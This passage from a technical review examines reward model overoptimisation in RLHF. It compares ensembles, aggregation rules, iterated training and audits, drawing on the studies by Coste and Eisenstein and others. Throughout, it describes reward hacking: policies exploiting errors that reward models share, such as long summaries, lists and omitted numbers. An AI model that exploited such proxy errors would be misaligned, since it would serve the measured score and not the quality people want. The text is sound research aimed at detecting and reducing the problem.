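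In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of iterated RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, and most results are averages over eight seeds.

The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at similar divergences when each round restarted from the original policy. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Results also improved a lot across rounds when the dataset stayed the same size, so the extra data explain only part of the improvement. Most gains came in the first three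 rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Restarting from the original policy worked better than continuing from the latest one. In theory, continuing has an attraction. If each round penalizes distance from the previous policy, the optimal policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y|x)\propto\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\cdots+r_k(x,y)}{\lambda}\right).$$

The policy in effect optimizes the sum of all the reward models, so errors that differ between rounds partly cancel, while errors common to every round accumulate. In practice, the policies that continued from one round to the next overoptimized early and did not recover. Their answers had lost variety, so the new reward model had no better alternatives to reinforce. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. This improved the average, but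 the seeds that had overoptimized most still did not recover.

These models are small. Because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, the experiment shows that retraining helps when the labels are correct by definition. If human raters prefer a confident wrong answer, retraining on more of their labels will reinforce the reward model's error.

Developers can also search for bad answers that a reward model overrates before a policy learns to produce them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) looks for answers that one reward model scores highly but on which two reward models disagree. It adds about 1,000 of them to the preference data as rejected answers and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Because the search requires disagreement, it can't find a bad answer that both models overrate.

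*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) leaves the reward model unchanged. During training, a separate language model reads the answers that the policy is learning to favor, looks for signs of exploitation and writes criteria describing them. A judge then lowers the reward of later answers that match the criteria. This could catch an error that every reward model makes, but only if the language model recognizes it as an error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that when developers keep updating the evaluator alongside the policy, the two can settle on a form of exploitation that is harder to detect.

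## Tests of ensembles as a remedy

If each reward model makes different errors, a developer can train several and reward the policy only for answers that the group scores highly. Such an ensemble reduces seed-specific errors but can't remove errors that all its members share. How much it helps depends on how different the members are and how their scores are combined.

### Rules for combining scores

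Let $r_1,\dots,r_k$ be the scores that $k$ reward models give to one answer. The simplest rule takes their mean, $\bar r$. Two others take the median or the minimum, also called the worst case. A fourth rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation $s$ of the scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (October 2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues subtract $c\,s^2$, the variance times a weight $c$ that the developer chooses.

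Every rule for combining the members' scores, except the mean, needs those scores to have a common zero. Eisenstein and colleagues ensure this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. For example, if a member scores a pair at 51 and 49, training can subtract 50 from all its scores without changing any prediction. The pair's scores become 1 and −1, and its penalty falls to zero.

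Suppose that, in the South Africa example, the five models give the greeting to Pretoria scores of 2.3, −0.2, −0.4, −0.7 and −1.0, and give the plain answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Rule | Formula | Greeting | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 alone | $r_1$ | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Mean | $\bar r=\frac1k\sum_i r_i$ | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Median | middle score | −0.40 | 0.40 |
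| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | $\bar r-s$ | −1.18 | 0.26 |
| Mean minus half the variance | $\bar r-0.5\,s^2$ | −0.70 | 0.39 |

Only model 1 scores the greeting above the plain answer, and all the rules score the plain answer higher. Suppose the policy finds a version of the greeting that model 1 scores at 5.0 while the other models' scores stay the same. Its mean rises to 0.54, which is higher than the plain answer's. The median and the minimum don't change, so the policy gains nothing under those rules. The mean minus the standard deviation falls to −1.71, so under that rule the policy loses reward when only model 1's score rises. The drawback of a conservative rule is that it treats an excellent answer the same way if only one model scores it highly.

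### A formula that contains three of the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive most of these rules from one principle. Imagine an adversary who can change the weight of each ensemble member in the average. The weights $w_i$ start out equal, and the adversary pays a price $\lambda$ per unit of KL divergence for moving away from that. The reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

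$$\tilde r = \min_w \Big\{\sum_i w_i r_i + \lambda \sum_i w_i\log(k w_i)\Big\}.$$

The best weights for the adversary are proportional to $e^{-r_i/\lambda}$, which favors the members with low scores. Substituting them gives

$$\tilde r = -\lambda\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-r_i/\lambda}\Big).$$

The result approaches the mean as $\lambda$ grows, because the adversary can barely change the weights, and approaches the minimum as $\lambda$ nears zero, because almost all the weight goes to the lowest score. The original greeting gets −0.07 at $\lambda=10$, −0.41 at $\lambda=1$, −0.84 at $\lambda=0.1$ and −0.98 at $\lambda=0.01$. If the scores come from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$, which is the variance penalty with $c=1/(2\lambda)$. The median isn't a special case of the formula.

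Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\lambda$ equal to the KL penalty coefficient in RLHF, so that developers no longer have to tune $c$. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Coste and colleagues, who got good results with $c=0.5$ and a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives $c=50$. A large variance penalty can also produce absurd rewards. At $\lambda=0.1$, the Gaussian version scores the greeting at −8.7, far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the Gaussian version as a default, because five members are too few to estimate anything beyond a mean and a variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members.

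They also show that uncertainty alone doesn't justify caution. If we treat $e^{r/\lambda}$ as the probability that an answer is optimal and average it over the members, both minus signs in the formula become plus signs. Disagreement then raises the reward, and the greeting gets 2.14 at $\lambda=0.1$. A developer who penalizes disagreement assumes that the policy will seek out overrated answers, which is reasonable in RLHF but doesn't follow from probability theory. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test its formulas on a reward model.

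### Results with a gold model

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues in using a large gold model both to supply the preferences and to score the results. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions and preference data. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble normally had five members, trained on the same 46,000 prompts, with output heads randomly initialized and data shuffled differently for each member. These are finetune ensembles, since all members of one size started from the same pretrained model.

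Human raters often disagree with one another about a quarter of the time or more. To imitate this, the researchers ran the experiments with 25% of the gold model's labels flipped, as well as with the original labels.

With 44-million-parameter reward models and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all the ensembles beat the average single model in best-of-n. They improved the gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract says 70%). Under noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score eventually led to overoptimization, while using the minimum or a variance penalty did not.

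The percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. Win rates suggest a more modest gain. With noisy labels, the minimum rule's pick had a higher gold score than a single model's pick on 58.3% of prompts. The win rates against single models with noisy labels, in percent, were as follows for the smallest and largest reward models.

| Reward model size | Best-of-12,500, mean | Best-of-12,500, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
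|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

The choice of rule mattered more in PPO than in best-of-n. With the smallest reward models, a policy trained on the mean did no better than one trained on a single model. The win rates for PPO varied by three to four points across the five single models used as opponents, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

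Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without visibly lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. In a run of 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, the ensembles with the small penalty stayed stable.

The five 44-million-parameter reward models had similar validation losses, but only some overoptimized in best-of-n. The one with the highest loss did not, so a developer could not have used validation loss to pick a seed that avoids overoptimization. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore moved the policy toward answers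 on which the models disagreed.

Going from three members to four gave a noticeable improvement, and a fifth added little.

### Finetune and pretrain ensembles in best-of-n

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that shared a pretraining run with ensembles of five that were each pretrained separately. Each ensemble's score is the mean of its five models' scores. The next table shows the percentage of prompts on which the T5-XXL evaluator scored the chosen answer above an answer from the starting policy.

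| Task and reward model size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, best of 64, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR, best of 64, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR, best of 64, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness, best of 32, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness, best of 32, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpfulness, best of 32, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

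The order is the same in every row. In comparisons judged by PaLM 2, which had no access to the preference data, both kinds of ensemble also did better than single models. Pretrain ensembles did significantly better than finetune ensembles on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness.

The gains from ensembling are modest compared with those from using a larger model. On TL;DR, five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models, with 3.9 billion parameters in total, do about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model. Five 220-million-parameter models do clearly worse than one 770-million-parameter model. A developer with money for more pretraining might therefore do as well by training one larger reward model, although on Helpfulness the five 770-million-parameter models do slightly better than the single 3-billion-parameter model.

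The theory from earlier sections predicts gains of about this size. Averaging five reward models leaves the part of the score they share unchanged and divides the variance of the rest by five. For the largest TL;DR models, 11% of the score variance comes from the fine-tuning seed and 13% from the pretraining seed. A finetune ensemble reduces only the fine-tuning part, which cuts the variance of the combined score to 91% of a single model's. A pretrain ensemble reduces both parts and cuts it to 81%. The evaluator was pretrained separately, so its score is related only to the part that all seeds share, and the gain in its score should be proportional to one over the square root of the combined score's variance.

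The table below compares this prediction with the actual increase in the evaluator's average gain over a single model on TL;DR. The actual figures are ranges because they depend on the starting policy's score, estimated earlier at −1.2 to −1.4.

| Reward model size | Finetune, predicted | Finetune, actual | Pretrain, predicted | Pretrain, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 2% | 2–3% | 9% | 10–12% |
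| 770 million | 3% | 4% | 13% | 16–18% |
| 3 billion | 5% | 6% | 11% | 12–14% |

The prediction uses only the disagreement among reward models, with no information about ensembles, and it comes close in every case except the 770-million-parameter pretrain ensemble. It also implies that averaging even an unlimited number of 3-billion-parameter models with different pretrainings would raise the gain by only about 15%, most of which five models already achieve.

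The same reasoning explains why the mean usually did best. If the members disagree about equally on every answer, a conservative rule lowers every score by roughly the same amount. That doesn't change the ranking, but the rule's estimate is noisier than the mean. For five independent Gaussian errors of variance 1, the mean has variance 0.20, the median and the standard-deviation penalty (the mean minus the standard deviation) both have 0.29, and the minimum has 0.45. At 3 billion parameters, these variances predict gains of 11% for the mean, 10% for the median and the standard-deviation penalty, and 7% for the minimum. The actual gains were about 13% for the mean, 9% for the median, 10% for the standard-deviation penalty and 8% for the minimum.

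Conservative rules can do better than the mean only if reward models disagree more on the answers they overrate. There is a hint of this with the smallest models on TL;DR, where the minimum and the standard-deviation penalty did slightly better than the mean. The reward models of Coste and colleagues were mostly smaller still, and many had been trained on flipped labels, which plausibly explains why conservative rules helped more in their experiments.

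### Ensembles in RLHF

The ensembles made a larger difference in RLHF. The table gives the T5-XXL evaluator's average score for each task at a loose setting of $\lambda$, again using the mean.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, $\lambda=0.01$, 220 million | −1.784 | −1.310 | −0.817 |
| TL;DR, $\lambda=0.01$, 770 million | 1.429 | 1.562 | 2.037 |
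| TL;DR, $\lambda=0.01$, 3 billion | 1.728 | 2.356 | 2.366 |
| Helpfulness, $\lambda=0.025$, 220 million | −0.349 | 0.041 | 1.220 |
| Helpfulness, $\lambda=0.025$, 770 million | 1.511 | 2.204 | 2.293 |
| Helpfulness, $\lambda=0.025$, 3 billion | 2.321 | 2.476 | 2.551 |

With pretrain ensembles, loosening $\lambda$ lowered the evaluator's score only for the 220-million-parameter reward models. Single models and finetune ensembles overoptimized more often.

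The advantage of separate pretrainings is much less consistent than in best-of-n. On TL;DR it is large at 770 million parameters and almost zero at 3 billion. At the other four values of $\lambda$, the 3-billion-parameter finetune ensemble scores slightly higher than the pretrain ensemble. The near-tie depends on the aggregation rule, however. With the median, the pretrain ensemble leads by 2.431 to 2.206 at $\lambda=0.01$, and with the standard-deviation penalty by 2.398 to 2.171.

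Comparing scores at the same $\lambda$ is also slightly unfair to the pretrain ensemble. In the Gaussian model, the evaluator's gain at a given $\lambda$ depends only on what the reward models have in common, so a single model, a finetune ensemble and a pretrain ensemble should reach the same score. The benefit of averaging would appear as a smaller KL divergence, because the policy would no longer shift toward errors that cancel in the average. At $\lambda=0.5$, where the policy stays close to its starting point, the three scores for the largest models are indeed nearly equal, at −0.736, −0.707 and −0.744.

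Eisenstein and colleagues plot score against KL divergence and conclude that pretrain ensembles consistently do better. Their main chart uses the median, and their tables don't list the KL divergence, so we can't check the claim for the mean. The tables also have no error bars. On XSum/NLI, where the reward is for factual accuracy, ensembles helped little and the two kinds performed about the same.

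Pretraining diversity helped in every best-of-n comparison, and in RLHF it protected small reward models a great deal. But it is not always better. With the largest reward models and the mean, five fine-tuning runs from a single pretraining run did about as well on TL;DR with a small fraction of the compute. Nobody has run this comparison with base models close to the size of current ones.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

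Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles with a conservative rule and a small KL penalty prevent overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce it but do not eliminate it.

The difference probably comes mainly from the source of the labels. In the gold-model design, any error the gold model makes counts as true quality. The 25% label noise doesn't change this, because random flips favor no particular kind of answer, whereas human raters can repeatedly favor the same kind. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, had a separate language model judge the largest reward models' policies, and read the policies' answers for signs of exploitation that every ensemble member rewarded.

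They also argue that the PPO results may come from policies that had not finished training. Coste and colleagues measured score and KL divergence throughout a run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each $\lambda$. The stable 10,000-step run makes it less likely that this explains the whole difference.

### Cheaper substitutes

A full ensemble multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring by the number of members. Designs that need less compute have the members share weights, which also makes them share errors.

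The ensemble design that needs the least computation gives one network several scoring heads. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared three heads on a shared network with three complete reward models, using the minimum score in both cases. The reward models and the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. After 15 passes of PPO, averaged over three seeds, the two ensembles reached similar gold scores. The three-headed model did better than a single reward model, with which the gold score showed the usual rise and fall. The heads needed one pass through the preference data, while each complete model was trained for three.

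The similar result is less surprising because the three complete models also came from one fine-tuned language model. The experiment shows that heads can replace a small finetune ensemble, but it included no pretrain ensemble for comparison. Ahmed and colleagues write that they chose three members because earlier work had found no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gain from adding a fourth.

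LoRA ensembles give each member its own low-rank adapter on a frozen base model, so the members can encode answers differently, unlike heads that share one network. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) reports that an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. But all the adapters share the same base model, so every member keeps the error from its pretraining seed.

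Weight averaging, in a method called WARM, trains several reward models and averages their weights into one network. If the members' weights are close together, the score changes almost linearly between them, so

$$r\Big(\frac1k\sum_i w_i\Big)\approx\frac1k\sum_i r(w_i),$$

and one network does approximately what the mean of the ensemble would do. Scoring then costs no more than with a single model. The members normally have to start from the same pretrained weights, because the average of two unrelated networks is usually useless, and this rules out a pretrain ensemble. The merged network also gives a single score, so the developer can no longer see any disagreement or penalize it.

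*UMM-RM*, which first appeared in December 2025, builds the diversity inside one network. Fu and Xue copy each feed-forward layer of a fine-tuned language model into eight "experts". One expert processes every token, and a router picks two, four or six of the other seven. After training the model on preferences, they average the experts' weights back into a layer of the original size, with 75% of the weight on the expert that is always active. They set the remaining weights using 1,000 preference pairs.

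They compared this model with an ensemble of four seeds, all based on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. Training took about four hours for the ensemble, two for the merged model and one for an ordinary reward model. The merged model scored a batch as fast as an ordinary model, while the ensemble took four times as long. GPT-4.1 nano then compared answers from the PPO policies. The version trained with six routed experts won 22.0% of comparisons with the mean ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The version with four won 11.8% and lost 17.1%.

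These results should be treated with caution. The merged model's gold score still fell after its peak, though by less than an ordinary reward model's. The ordinary TinyLlama reward model was right on 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing, yet the mean of four seeds was right on 55.0%. Averaging models that are usually wrong should not produce one that is usually right, so something other than the seed probably differed, and the baselines are a poor test of ensembles. Fu and Xue also copied all eight experts from one checkpoint, so every expert started with any errors from that checkpoint's pretraining.

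### Caution before RLHF

A developer can also be cautious earlier, by keeping the policy close to its starting point in a first round of preference training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this can make later reward hacking worse. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379 for DPO's coefficient $\beta$, which works like the weight on a KL divergence penalty.

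They then trained each policy further on grade-school math problems. The reward was the mean score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, each trained on a different resampling of general preference data, and the true measure was the share of correct final answers. For each run, they divided both measures by their starting values, subtracted the true measure from the reward, and summed the difference over all steps where it was positive. This total, their measure of hacking damage, was 31.1 for the lowest $\beta$, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest. The average disagreement among the three reward models also rose with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09.

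The evidence is weak. It comes from three runs, with no reported repeats from other seeds, and three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The difference was negative for most of training, meaning that accuracy had grown more than reward relative to their starting values, and the damage measure ignores those steps. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the difference fell to −3 million, which suggests that the starting reward was close to zero and dividing by it produced meaningless numbers. The KL penalty in the second stage also grew with $\beta$, so the runs differed in more than their first stage.

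Sahoo and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves it less room to improve honestly. But the policies' entropy, a measure of that variety, was almost the same at all three values of $\beta$. The proof in the paper's appendix also contradicts the explanation, because it shows that entropy rises with $\beta$.

Even if the effect is real, it provides little evidence about conservative ways of combining scores, because all three policies trained on the ensemble's mean, which doesn't penalize disagreement. To find out whether taking the minimum score or penalizing spread would have limited the damage, the researchers would have to repeat the second stage with those rules, using several seeds for each.

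## Errors that reward models from every seed share

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for errors that survive averaging by training some policies against the mean score of a pretrain ensemble and others against its individual members. They found five behaviors that were far more common after training than in the starting policy or the preference data, and the ensembles prevented none of them.

| Task | Habit | Preference data | After RLHF against the ensemble |
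|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Answering with a list | About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies | About 50% of replies |
| TL;DR | Writing long summaries | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Average length doubles |
| TL;DR | Copying from the post | Preferred summaries copy slightly more | Longest copied passage doubles |
| XSum/NLI | Writing short summaries | None used | Length falls quickly |
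| XSum/NLI | Leaving out numbers | None used | Numbers quickly become rarer |

Three of the five policies trained against a single reward model also used lists in about half their replies, while the other two used them less. Those two policies' reward models may not have overrated lists, or the policies may have tried too few lists to learn that lists scored well. Either way, averaging doesn't remove an error that most reward models in the ensemble make. If three of them give lists an extra point and two give them nothing extra, the average still gives lists an extra 0.6 points.

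### From a slight preference to doubled length

A barely visible preference in the reward model can change a policy a lot. Let $L$ be a summary's length, measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average, and suppose the reward model adds $wL$ to its score. If lengths are Gaussian and unrelated to the rest of the score, the optimal RLHF policy's average length is $w/\lambda$ standard deviations above the starting policy's, where $\lambda$ is the KL penalty coefficient.

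Eisenstein and colleagues used $\lambda=0.01$ for the summaries that doubled in length. With this $\lambda$, a $w$ of 0.05 raises the average length by five standard deviations, which would double it if the standard deviation were a fifth of the average. The same $w$ would be almost undetectable in the preference data, because people would choose the longer of two otherwise equal summaries 51.2% of the time if their lengths differed by one standard deviation.

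Suppose five reward models from different seeds have values of $w$ from 0.03 to 0.07. Their mean is 0.05, so averaging their scores changes nothing. Taking the minimum score reduces the effect, but length still rises by about three standard deviations, because even the least biased model scores longer summaries higher.

A preference for lists could be just as hard to see. The starting policy had learned from the preferred replies, so it probably used lists about 8% of the time. At $\lambda=0.05$, the setting for that experiment, an average bonus of 0.12 points would raise the optimal policy's rate to 50%. With that bonus, a reply with a list would beat an equally good reply without one about 53% of the time, and lists would be less than one percentage point more common among preferred replies than among rejected ones.

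The evidence that the reward models share these tendencies is stronger than the evidence that each habit makes answers worse. Nobody asked people to judge the habits separately, and some readers may prefer a longer summary or a list. But the policies had moved far outside the preference data, so the data gave little reason to trust the high scores.

### Why ensembles helped little with factuality

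Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that ensembles brought only small gains on XSum/NLI because every reward model led its policy to the same simple strategy of writing less.

One article in the dataset reports that the footballer Sam Sodje appeared in court with three brothers on charity fraud charges. A summary that mentions his career, the court appearance, the number of brothers and the charge makes four claims. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, all four would be right 81% of the time. A summary limited to a footballer's court appearance would be right about 95% of the time but much less informative.

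Even a perfect judge of factual accuracy could prefer the shorter of two summaries. In that case, the problem is the developer's choice of what to reward, and training reward models from more seeds cannot correct it.

### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

How much averaging helps depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of each model's error and $\rho_e$ the average correlation between two models' errors. This differs from the correlation $\rho$ between their scores, which also includes true quality. The average error of $J$ models has variance

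$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho_e\right).$$

The formula comes from adding $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, then dividing by $J^2$. Afrin and Shihab use it to define an effective number of models,

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho_e},$$

which is how many models with unrelated errors would give an equally accurate average. Five models with an error correlation of 0.5 count as 1.67, and even an unlimited number would count as only 2.

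In the earlier worked example, with 64 answers to choose from, the true gain is $2.34\times0.60$ divided by the standard deviation of the combined score. The next table compares the possible ensembles.

| What ranks the answers | Error variance | Effective number of models | True gain | Score's overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | 0.32 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 0.78 |
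| Mean of five pretraining seeds | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean of unlimited pretraining seeds | 0.15 | 2.67 | 1.62 | 0.41 |
| True quality | 0 | | 1.81 | 0 |

Even an unlimited number of seeds would close only about half the gap between using one reward model and selecting perfectly. Five pretraining seeds achieve most of that improvement. The rest of the gap comes from errors that all the reward models share.

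Studies of language model judges report similarly low effective numbers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open judges count as 3.51 independent ones. Two judges trained from Qwen with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If those correlations held in larger panels, five seeds would count as about 2.0 independent judges and five different models as about 2.6.

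Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one text follows from another. The panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. These judges gave verdicts instead of continuous scores, so the figures shouldn't be applied directly to reward models.

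### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that comparing the scores of reward models can't by itself measure their shared error. Take any quantity $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the answers to a prompt. Add it to true quality and subtract it from the shared error:

$$q' = q+h, \qquad b' = b-h.$$

The sum $q'+b'$ equals $q+b$, so every reward model's score stays the same. So do their rankings, their average and their disagreements.

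All five models scored the evasive answer about South Africa's president above 1.5. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the answer is excellent or the models share an error, because the scores would be the same either way. We know that the answer is poor only because we can see that it names no president.

In the worked example, this leaves a variance of 0.75 that could come from quality, shared error or both. Choosing the best of 64 answers with one reward model would bring a true gain of 1.76 if all of that variance came from quality, and zero if all of it came from shared error.

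Low disagreement can even accompany a less accurate ensemble. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. After removing the constants that don't affect ranking, its expected value is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho_e).$$

The expected disagreement and the variance of the average error add up to $\sigma^2$, so any error that doesn't show up as disagreement stays in the average. In the worked example, five pretraining seeds have an expected disagreement of 0.20 and leave an error variance of 0.20. Five fine-tuning seeds have an expected disagreement of only 0.08 but leave an error variance of 0.32, so a developer who picked the ensemble with less disagreement would get the less accurate one.

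### Measuring shared error from outside

Measuring the shared error requires information from outside the ensemble. The common method of subtracting a stronger model's score from the ensemble's score includes the stronger model's error in the estimate. If the ensemble's score is $q+z$ and the stronger model's score is $q+\eta$, where $q$ is the true quality and $z$ and $\eta$ are the errors, the difference is $z-\eta$. When the errors are uncorrelated, the variance of this difference is $\mathrm{Var}(z)+\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$, which overestimates $\mathrm{Var}(z)$.

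The developer subtracts the same $\eta$ from every member's score, so the extra variance looks exactly like shared error. Wrong labels can cause a similar problem in studies of judges, because every judge that answers a mislabeled question correctly appears to make the same mistake.

Afrin and Shihab's remedy uses two outside measures, with errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. If these are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's error, they cancel in the covariance of the two remainders:

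$$\mathrm{Cov}(z-\eta_1,\ z-\eta_2)=\mathrm{Var}(z).$$

In a simulation where the true error variance was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one outside measure whose own error variance was 1, and 0.623 with two such measures.

The method fails if even one outside measure shares the ensemble's error. In the worked example, the mean of five pretraining seeds has an error variance of 0.20, of which 0.15 is shared error. If one outside measure also contains that shared error, subtracting the measure cancels the shared error in one of the two remainders. The covariance includes only error present in both remainders, so the estimate falls to 0.05, even if the other measure is perfect.

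A separate reward model trained on similar preferences is therefore a risky choice. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work differently, such as an exact check of a math answer and a separate language model judge.

### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab audited five open reward models, three built on DeBERTa, an older language model, and one each on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. Measured against a separate Llama-based reward model, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. The true number could be higher, because any independent error in the Llama-based model counts as an error the panel shares.

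A second audit used grade-school math problems from GSM8K, which have exact answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems and got at least one right on 44 problems. The mean of the five reward models picked a right answer for 12 of those 44. The single reward model that had done best on separate calibration data picked one for 9.

Four other ways of combining the scores, including the minimum and a disagreement penalty, found 11 to 13 right answers, and none was reliably better than the mean. The mean of five reward models picked a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single reward model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), but combining the scores still missed most of the available right answers. The answer-writing model solved only 3% of problems, so these results may not apply to stronger models.

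Two separate reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, were also tested as the two outside measures. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two measures of quality with unrelated errors should be positively correlated, so the method's assumptions probably fail on open-ended prompts. The full method has therefore worked only in simulation.

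Finally, Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on how much a selected answer's score could overstate its quality. They used exact answers as one outside measure and the Llama-based reward model as the other, with one pair of answers for each of 80 problems. The median estimated error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the limits were valid but too loose to be useful in all 855 cases. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

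### Which errors different reward models share

Developers can test for particular shared errors by writing pairs of answers that differ in a known flaw. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such pairs covering 13 kinds of flaw. For the questions on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each one to add a single flaw, keeping the length and structure the same. The remaining pairs came from an existing general benchmark.

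Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. When the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, GRM-Llama-3.2 preferred the good answer only 21% of the time and FsfairX-LLaMA3 only 40%, while the other six did so 57% to 77% of the time. For each kind of flaw, at most two of the eight models preferred the flawed answer in most pairs.

Different reward models seem to share only some of their errors. Two models built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 21% and 76% on missing caveats, so the base model alone doesn't determine this failure. An ensemble whose members were trained on different preference data might catch some errors that an ensemble whose members differ only in seed can't.

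Once someone has identified an error, developers can also correct it directly. Liu and colleagues used pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked wrongly to estimate how its hidden states differed between good and flawed answers. They then made the scoring head less sensitive to those differences, without retraining the model. On the kinds of flaw they targeted, models preferred the good answer more often, by an average of 21.1 percentage points. The method depends on people recognizing the flaw and supplying examples, information that an ensemble's scores don't contain.

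### Uncertainty far from the training data

Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the two labels are about equally likely, but underestimate it far from the training data. RLHF can move a policy so far from that data that all the reward models extend the same mistaken trend.

In the length example, suppose the five values of $w$ are 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07. A summary 20 standard deviations longer than average gets a mean length bonus of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.32 among the models. The mean bonus grows with length about three times as fast as the disagreement does, so the reward still rises with length after subtracting the standard deviation. Subtracting half the variance instead makes the reward fall with length, but only for summaries more than 200 standard deviations longer than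 average.

Real reward models can share a trend that their training data don't support, even if that trend isn't a straight line. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that Monte Carlo dropout may have the same weakness. This method estimates uncertainty by scoring an answer repeatedly with different parts of the network switched off. They call for methods that explicitly represent how far an answer is from the preference data.

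### Distance-aware uncertainty

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced one such method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP replaces the network's final layer with one whose uncertainty grows as an input's hidden state gets farther from those of the training examples. It also constrains the earlier layers so that unfamiliar inputs are less likely to end up close to familiar ones.

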